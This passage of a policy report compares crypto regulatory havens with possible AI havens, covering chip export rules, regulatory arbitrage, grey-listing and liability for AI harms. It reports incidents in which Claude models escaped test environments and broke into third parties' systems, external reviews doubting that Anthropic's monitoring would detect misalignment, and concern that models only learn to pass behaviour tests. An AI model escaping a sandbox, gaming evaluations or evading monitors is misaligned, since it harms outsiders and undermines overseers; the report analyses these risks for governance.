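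The Commission may soon test these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to an October article in The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the act exempts such testing as research.

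If those lawyers are right, the EU can regulate what a developer sells in Europe but has much less power over what the developer does in its laboratories before a sale. A developer could then test dangerous systems in a haven, or use them only inside the company, and offer Europeans a safer product. Countries where crypto exchanges had customers faced a similar difficulty, since they could block an exchange's website but could not inspect its wallets.

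The EU also has less leverage over AI developers than the United States had over Binance, which needed American traders and dollar banks. A developer that left the European market would lose a lot of revenue, but it could keep training models with American chips, money and staff. Apple and Meta have already delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

### American control over chips

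The United States can restrict the equipment AI developers would need if they moved abroad, a power no crypto haven had over exchanges. Malta could not stop Binance from renting servers elsewhere. But nearly all the chips that leading AI developers use come from American designers, and American export rules also cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened these controls in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the UAE.

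For the five newly listed countries, the rule makes an exception for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. Anthropic could use the exception to put chips in a data centre in Singapore, subject to reporting. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would apparently lose the exception and need a licence for new chips. This gives American developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States even when they build data centres abroad.

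The same rule restricts a data centre anywhere in the world if it uses advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, far fewer than the 32,000 needed for the training run described above. The rule also applies to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, so a Chinese developer cannot get around it by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the existing limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the claims in the rule about past remote access contestable.

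The rule also removed the control category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. This may make it easier for a developer to send its models to servers abroad. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department could restrict a particular model by letter, without such a category.

Chip controls have gaps. Smugglers have moved restricted chips through third countries, older chips are already spread around the world, and China makes its own. If the computing power needed for training keeps falling, the controls will also stop fewer developers. The controls do much more to keep a company like OpenAI in the United States than to stop a small team from adapting a downloaded model.

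### The threat to tax foreign data centres

On 20 November 2026, the day after the chip rule took effect, President Trump said that American companies that built data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take them all, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He also said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

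Trump said his administration would not let a proposed data centre in Finland go ahead. But he did not say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it might begin (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Congress would normally have to pass a new tax. The threat also fits poorly with the chip rule, which made an exception for American companies that want to use chips in places such as Singapore.

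Even a vague threat can discourage construction. A data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to pay for itself, so lenders must consider what the government might do long after they lend the money. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described the warning as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf, but did not report that any had stopped.

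American developers have reasons to build data centres abroad, but lighter AI regulation is probably not the main one. The Associated Press reported that many American communities had turned against data centres and that anger over electricity prices had helped elect politicians who promised to restrict the centres. A country with spare power and quick building permits could attract a data centre without changing its AI laws. An American company that built there would still be subject to American rules.

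### A model of arbitrage and capture

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, three scholars of law and technology, describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one country it runs as follows:

1. The government decides whether to regulate. It may decline because it sees little harm, because enforcement would cost too much or because companies have influenced it.
2. If it regulates, companies comply with the rules or evade them.
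3. If they evade, the government either enforces the rules more aggressively, including against companies abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
4. If enforcement makes the market too expensive, companies may withdraw from it.

The game between regulators and companies can end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Binance partially evaded US regulation for years, until prosecutors enforced the law and the exchange agreed to comply. Google and Meta withdrew from China instead of accepting its censorship rules.

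Regulation works differently when many countries regulate at once, because they also compete for investment. Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or they may harmonise their rules. Companies may adopt one large market's standard worldwide because making several versions of a product costs too much. Or countries may insist on such different rules that companies have to build separate products or leave some markets.

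Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the longer article behind the model, presents this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If a country tolerates companies that shop for lighter rules, its own rules protect people less. If it shuts out companies that don't follow its rules, its people lose access to products and companies lose the savings of serving one large market. The article suggests that groups of similar countries may try to agree on common rules, but that national rivalry will make this difficult.

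Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In this model, companies can encourage it by playing countries off against each other. The three scholars argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of EU privacy law. This overstates the case, since the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. But it did so only after other European regulators overruled its plan not to impose a fine, so the example still supports the scholars' concern about home states.

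In 2025, after Trump had cancelled several of Biden's AI safety measures, they suggested that the new policy might draw companies that want lighter rules to move operations to the United States. A European developer unhappy with the AI Act would be more likely to look to the United States than to the Bahamas, because the United States also has the chips, investors and staff. It would still have to follow the act to sell its models in Europe.

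The model gives no probabilities and treats regulation mainly as a way for governments to protect people in their own countries. It therefore explains little about a home state cutting off foreign customers, as the United States did in June 2026. But the scholars' forecast that countries would guard computing and data as strategic assets fits the chip rule of that November.

### Whether governments should compete for AI companies

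Governments often say they must regulate lightly to stay ahead of a rival, usually China or the United States. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this strategy defeats itself. A country gives up safety rules for a lead, but its rivals soon catch up and feel the same pressure to drop their own rules. Every country then ends up in roughly the same position as before, with less protection.

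Abiri, a law professor, challenges three assumptions behind the strategy:

- **A lead will last.** Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Rules slow innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and Abiri argues that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- **Winning makes a country safer.** Weaker rules could spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, including to the country's enemies.

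Abiri's argument that leads are short-lived is plausible, particularly if distillation works as Anthropic describes. But if abilities spread within months, strict rules in the United States will not keep dangerous models from appearing elsewhere. The argument therefore supports agreements between countries better than it supports strict rules in one of them.

Malta's crypto licences suggest that companies will accept strict rules if doing so gives them access to enough customers. Small havens cannot offer that many customers on their own.

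In July 2025, Human Progress, a website that promotes free markets and innovation, republished an article defending competition between governments. The article compares governments to restaurants, which serve customers better because the customers can go next door. It adds that regulation often protects large companies from new competitors, and that OpenAI's early warnings about AI risk may have served this purpose. Its model is shipping, where American registers held half of the world's capacity in the 1950s but hold 0.57% today, while Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong together have more than half. The article suggests that Singapore, Estonia, the UAE and El Salvador could become similar "flags of convenience" for AI.

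Competition between countries lets them try different AI rules and learn from each other's results, which is useful because nobody knows yet which rules work best. A company that can leave is also less exposed to arbitrary decisions by a minister. But an AI model may harm people in a country that had no part in choosing the model's rules, and Romano's defence of competition in corporate law does not extend to such cases.

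Shipping is also an imperfect comparison, because a shipowner can change a vessel's flag with paperwork and keep using the same ports, while a developer that moves its headquarters may lose access to chips. Estonia can offer AI companies low taxes and easy incorporation, but not an escape from European AI rules, because it applies the EU's AI Act.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, warns that developers may move to places with weaker safety requirements, but gives no example of one that has. It proposes that countries recognise each other's safety certificates and that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they train and test their models. This would spare companies repeated tests, which small companies can least afford. But if every country had to accept every other's AI certificates, developers would have a reason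 to look for the quickest certifier. ESMA's review of Malta illustrated this danger for crypto licences.

### Whether the threat to leave is enough

A company can influence a government by threatening to leave, even if it never leaves. Suppose a developer will bring a country €10 billion in taxes and wages, and ministers think a new rule has a 5% chance of driving it away. The expected loss is €500 million. If ministers value the rule at less than that, they may drop it, even though they think the company would almost certainly stay.

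In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU still adopted the law the next year, with duties for general-purpose models. Some provisions became milder during the negotiations, but Mistral, a French developer with no intention of leaving Europe, also lobbied for this with the French government's support, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's threat contributed.

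Companies can also threaten to delay a product, which costs them much less than moving. If a developer withholds a new model from Europe for six months, it keeps its headquarters, staff and data centres and loses only some sales. European businesses then complain to their own governments that competitors elsewhere have better tools. A crypto exchange could do this too, but its customers could usually buy much the same coins on other exchanges.

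Developers can warn Washington that China will take the lead in AI even if they stay where they are. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government, which described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". This warning does not depend on whether the company can move its chips or staff. It is also harder to test than a threat to leave, because a government can ask a company where it would go but cannot easily find out how much a safety rule would help China.

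So far, threats to leave or withhold products have probably influenced AI rules more than actual moves have, if only because no frontier developer has moved. But there is little evidence that such threats decided any particular law. Governments have their own reasons to regulate lightly, and a company's warning may help them justify what they already wanted to do.

### Which AI companies resemble crypto exchanges

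The closest match to a crypto firm is a small company that adapts downloadable models. Five people selling an unfiltered chatbot could incorporate in El Salvador, rent chips in another country and serve customers in Germany through a website. If Germany blocked the site, they could open another under a new name. German authorities could pressure payment companies and app stores, much as customers' home countries pressured the banks that served crypto exchanges, but they would have little power over the company itself.

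Companies that train their own models on rented computing are somewhat less mobile. Kaplan's figures suggest that a well-funded team could train a strong model outside the United States if it had the expertise and could get the chips. A government that wanted its own AI industry might supply the money and the data centre. A team supported this way would depend on its host much more than FTX depended on the Bahamas, and could not leave as easily if the rules changed.

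Data centres resemble mines or factories more than crypto exchanges, because operators can compare countries before they build but cannot move the expensive building afterwards. A government can promise them low taxes and quick permits, then raise the taxes once the building is full of chips.

Of all AI developers, the largest are the least able to move as crypto exchanges did. They can open foreign offices and serve customers from foreign data centres, but they cannot easily take their computing, staff and investors beyond the reach of US authorities. Their bargaining power comes mainly from how much governments want their models and investment.

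A developer is most mobile when it is new. Researchers who leave OpenAI to start a company have no data centres or long contracts, and can compare countries before they incorporate, as token sellers did in 2017. They lose much of that freedom once they have raised billions of dollars and ordered chips.

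## What follows when a haven fails, in crypto and in AI

The crypto cases are a rough guide to what would happen if a small AI company caused serious harm while based in a haven. The table compares the five places that took in large exchanges. "Failure" covers customers' losses and, in Malta's case, the departure of most of the industry before it was licensed.

| | Malta | The Bahamas | Singapore | Dubai | Abu Dhabi |
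|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Legal certainty under a new crypto law | Quick registration under a new crypto law | Payments licence from a respected regulator, with an exemption for applicants | A regulator only for crypto, with licences in stages | Licences for Binance's global exchange |
| Regulator's capacity | 230 staff in 2018, 550 in 2025 | Over 1,200 firms and funds to supervise before FTX came | Large central bank with few powers over customers' coins | New in 2022, full rules about a year later | Established regulator, depth of its Binance inspections unknown |
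| Failure | Most firms gone by 2020 | FTX, 2022 | Terraform, Three Arrows, Vauld and Hodlnaut, 2022; Tokenize, 2025 | Bybit theft, 2025, at a business Dubai did not license | Binance theft, 2026 |
| Where the victims lived | No large customer loss known | Almost all abroad | Many countries, including Singapore | Many countries | Almost all abroad |
| Who paid | Firms that had spent money on applying | Customers, until the estate repaid them at 2022 prices | Customers, lenders and investors | Bybit | Binance |
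| Reputational cost | Grey list 2021–22, mainly for other reasons; critical EU review in 2025 | Crypto transactions down over 70% by the end of 2023, partly because markets fell | Public criticism and Temasek's loss | Little visible; grey list 2022–24 for other reasons | Not yet clear |
| Tightening and delay | Strict licence after a light transitional period | New law 20 months after FTX | Segregation 29 months after TerraUSD, offshore licensing after 37 | Full rulebooks 3 months after FTX, but already planned | None known five weeks after the theft |
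| Industry in 2026 | EU licences for OKX, Crypto.com and others | 34 registered firms in June | 37 licensed firms | Over 60 licensed firms | Binance still there |

These cases follow a common sequence. A government courts an industry and lets firms operate before it can check them properly. One of the firms fails, and people abroad bear most of the losses. The government tightens its rules a year or more later, and the industry survives in some form.

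Only the Bahamas went through the whole sequence. Malta's first attempt failed because it lacked licensed firms, not because of a collapse. The firms that failed in Singapore had no crypto licence there, and Dubai avoided losses at FTX's local company partly by luck. Havens where nothing dramatic happened have attracted less attention, so the failure rate among these five is probably higher than among havens generally.

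Even the number of surviving firms differs by source. *Caribbean crypto* (Dimsdale and Christian, 2026) counts 19 authorised firms in the Bahamas in June, when the regulator's register listed 34. The paper's figure is close to the 20 firms that the regulator considered active in October.

### Losses outside the haven

Crypto firms in the Bahamas report $33.65 billion in customer assets, and Bahamian residents own about 0.05% of those assets. If better inspections cut expected losses by $100 million a year, local customers would save about $50,000, which would not pay for one extra inspector. A government would think the inspections worthwhile only if it cared about its reputation or about foreigners.

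An exchange's customers at least chose the exchange, but an AI model can harm people who have never used it or heard of the company that made it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the real computer systems of third parties during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet.

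These models were being tested at the time and were not serving customers. A regulator that licensed only the sale of AI products would have had no authority over the tests, much as the Bahamas had no authority over Alameda.

Some AI disasters would also harm the haven itself, which gives it a motive for caution that crypto havens lacked. A government can protect its residents from a crypto exchange's failure by keeping them off the exchange, but it has no similar way to protect them from a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help.

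Small countries would still have more reason than large ones to take the risk. Licence fees of $100 million a year would be worth about $250 to each Bahamian but only about 30 cents to each American, while a worldwide disaster would threaten both equally.

### What it takes to inspect an AI developer

An inspector can compare what a crypto exchange owes its customers with what it holds, but AI has no equivalent calculation. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra adds that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

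The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, gives some idea of what an inspection would involve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR then reviewed parts of a risk report in which Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

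Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess. But they mostly credited the limits of the models' abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

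This October review was fairly light. It relied on one document, Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Even so, examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only published reports would have formed too favourable a view of it.

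METR has since had much better access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them.

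The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had accepted the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report but found its evidence inadequate.

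METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. So specialists who could see almost everything still had to rely heavily on judgement, which outsiders cannot fully check.

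The volume of records is another obstacle. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for hacking incidents like those above and found three. It found the fourth only after it assembled more transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged. At five minutes per flagged transcript, one person would need more than 400 working years to review them. An inspector would have to use AI for this too, preferably without relying on the model under inspection.

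Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. A state regulator could get firmer authority by making access a condition of a licence, but expertise would be much harder to obtain. Malta's technology regulator, the MDIA, had 44 employees in 2025 for all its work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face also points out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that the software around a model can greatly change what it can do.

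A small state could use outside evaluators, as Malta used private agents to vet crypto firms, but those agents worked for the firms they vetted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Abu Dhabi's regulator would have struggled to meet that standard for Binance, in which a state-backed company held a $2 billion stake.

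Large countries face many of the same difficulties because no established methods exist. But they have more specialists to work on the problem and a better chance of getting a reluctant developer to cooperate.

### The cost of a bad reputation

If a haven's own residents lose little, most of its incentive to supervise firms well has to come from fear for its reputation. The FATF's grey list is the clearest test of how much a bad reputation harms a haven. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the effect of grey-listing using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. The FATF had grey-listed 28 of them.

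Investors may have other reasons to avoid a country that ends up on the list, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 variables that might explain the flows, including interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings in many combinations. They used lasso, a statistical method, to select the variables that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of a listing while controlling for both sets.

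Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time a country was listed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. A country that produces $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter, would therefore receive about $380 million less per quarter around that time.

The 7.6% estimate has important limits. Grey-listing accounts for only 0.7% of the observations. The main result counts three quarters on each side of the announcement as part of the event, and counting only one quarter on each side reduces the effect to 4.8%. Inflows tended to recover after the initial fall, so multiplying the 7.6% by the number of years a country stays on the list would overstate the loss. Several earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold cite found little or no effect.

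A newer estimate is much lower. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to measure only the effect of the formal listing, excluding changes that banks make earlier, during the FATF's evaluation, so their figure should be lower than the full cost. They also found that only 40–70% of the loss reversed when a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

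These averages fit the UAE poorly. Kida and Paetzold estimate that direct investment alone falls by 3.0% of quarterly GDP. For the UAE, with annual output of around $500 billion, that would mean about $15 billion over a year. Without the listing, direct investment in 2022 would then have been about $38 billion, compared with $21 billion the year before. That is possible in a boom, but the UAE, as a rich and well-connected country, seems more likely to have lost less than the average. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Malta left the list within a year, and its recovery from the pandemic hid any losses from the listing.

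The FATF listed neither country for its treatment of crypto customers, and the Bahamas kept its good ratings after FTX failed, so listing, the strongest reputational penalty in finance, did not follow the largest failure in any haven. Banks impose a less formal penalty. Dimsdale and Christian write that access to banks still limits offshore crypto business, even where the laws are mature. Their admission is more credible because they were writing for a legal directory and were otherwise enthusiastic about the Caribbean.

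The FATF sends assessors to each country and banks act on its lists, but AI has no comparable body. United Nations University describes the UN and G20 AI frameworks as guiding principles that have influence but no means of enforcement.

A few governments could start something similar, as the G7 did with the FATF. Chip exporters and cloud companies could treat a list of poorly supervised AI havens much as banks treat the grey list. This would need cooperation from the United States, which has so far used its chip controls mainly against China. Assessors would also need reliable tests. Without them, a haven could earn good marks for its written rules while its developers remained dangerous, as the Bahamas did with FTX.

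### Rules that come after the loss

Crypto regulators usually tightened their rules only after customers had lost money. The Bahamas took 20 months to do so after FTX collapsed, and Japan took about three years after Mt. Gox. Ignorance explains only part of the delay, since the Bahamas and Singapore had both noticed gaps in their laws before the failures of 2022.

Tighter rules pushed some firms out of China, Japan and Singapore. But the number of crypto firms in the Bahamas more than tripled between the end of 2022 and June 2026, despite the stricter law. Firms seem to have moved mostly when a government closed their business or would not license it. Malta is a partial exception, because many firms there gave up before the regulator had made a decision.

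A delay of 20 months would matter more in AI. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. At that pace, a haven as slow as the Bahamas would finish its new law about four releases after the model that caused the harm.

The new law might also achieve less, because closing a company does not recall model weights it has already published. The company's founders could start again in another country, as the founders of Three Arrows did after their fund failed.

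Some responses in AI have been faster. The US government restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release, before they were known to have caused any damage. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. But the United States has far more power over developers than a small haven would. Both companies also have large businesses to protect, while a small company selling an unfiltered model might have little to lose by continuing.

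### A $10 billion loss abroad

Suppose a company with 50 employees gets an AI licence in a small state and rents chips in another country. It modifies a downloadable model to never refuse a request, then publishes the new weights. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals and payment systems in Germany and the United States, causing $10 billion of damage. The company has $200 million in the bank and $100 million of insurance.

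The victims would first have to prove that the company was liable. An FTX customer could point to a balance in FTX's own records, but a German hospital would have no contract with the developer. The hospital would probably have to prove that the developer was careless and that the attack would have failed without this model. The developer would reply that the criminals were to blame and could have used another model.

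A German court would normally apply German law, because EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. The EU's new product liability law covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, so injured patients might be able to claim under it but the hospital could not. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, and the company might try to rely on that exemption.

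American victims would first have to show that the company had sufficient connections with the place where they sued. Even if they and the German hospital won, they would still need to enforce their judgments where the company kept its money. If the money was in the haven, courts there might refuse, especially if local law protected developers from liability for misuse, as El Salvador's does.

Insurance would add little. The insurer would pay no more than $100 million, and might dispute even that if a foreign government had backed the attack, since many cyber policies exclude such cases. The haven could require more cover, but insurers would be unlikely to sell a $10 billion policy to a company of this size. The United States handles a similar problem in nuclear power by making all reactor operators contribute after a serious accident, which provides around $16 billion. A haven with only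 a few small developers could not raise nearly that much.

The company's cash and insurance come to $300 million, or three cents for each dollar of damage, before legal costs. Its model would be worth almost nothing, because anyone could download it. FTX's estate had much more to work with:

| | FTX's estate | The AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of loss | Customers' balances in company records | Each victim has to prove damage and its cause |
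| Where the lost value went | Partly into investments and property that the estate could sell | Mostly destroyed |
| Resources | $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion expected in 2024 | $300 million |
| Chance of a later gain | Crypto and Anthropic shares rose in value | Very small |
| Courts | A US bankruptcy court with authority over most of the group | Courts in several countries, with no control over assets in the haven |
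| Others to sue | Former executives and firms that had received FTX's money | Criminals who may never be found, and perhaps suppliers |

The most important difference is that an AI failure can destroy value. When managers misuse deposits, a liquidator can often trace the money and recover some of it, but when a hospital cannot treat patients for a month, nobody gains an equal amount that a court could take back.

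Lawyers would look for a richer defendant, such as the developer of the original model or the company that rented out the chips, but they would have to show that it was also responsible. The haven's government would be unlikely to pay. Ten billion dollars is more than half the annual output of the Bahamas, and Dubai's crypto law expressly protects its regulator from liability for the firms it authorises. Most of the loss would therefore fall on the victims, their insurers and their own governments.

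A very large developer could pay $10 billion, as Binance replaced $6.3 billion after a theft. But the developers that could afford it are the least able to move to a haven.

### When nobody can repay the loss

Failures led to better crypto regulation, most clearly in Japan after Mt. Gox collapsed. Those failures hurt customers, but the losses were financial, and FTX's estate could later repay much of what its customers had lost. If an AI model helped somebody kill thousands of people, compensation could not undo the harm. Governments that waited for such a failure before writing strict rules would allow far more harm than they did with crypto.

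This argument can hold even if such a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a safety rule costs companies and customers $300 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would cause $10 billion of damage, the rule prevents an average of $100 million of damage a year, which is less than it costs. If the disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, the rule prevents an average of $1 billion a year and is worth having. Many people would also give deaths more weight than any such calculation does.

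One counterargument is that nobody knows these probabilities, while the harms of strict rules are more certain. METR judged the catastrophic risks it reviewed at Anthropic to be low in mid-2026. Strict rules can delay useful products and drive out sound companies, as Malta's licence may have done. The American order of June 2026 cut off customers around the world because of a weakness that Anthropic said other models shared. If Cotra is right that the science is immature, governments could force developers to pay for tests that reveal little.

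These are good reasons to choose rules carefully, but weaker reasons to wait for a disaster. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a government that waited for clear evidence might not get it before the damage was done.
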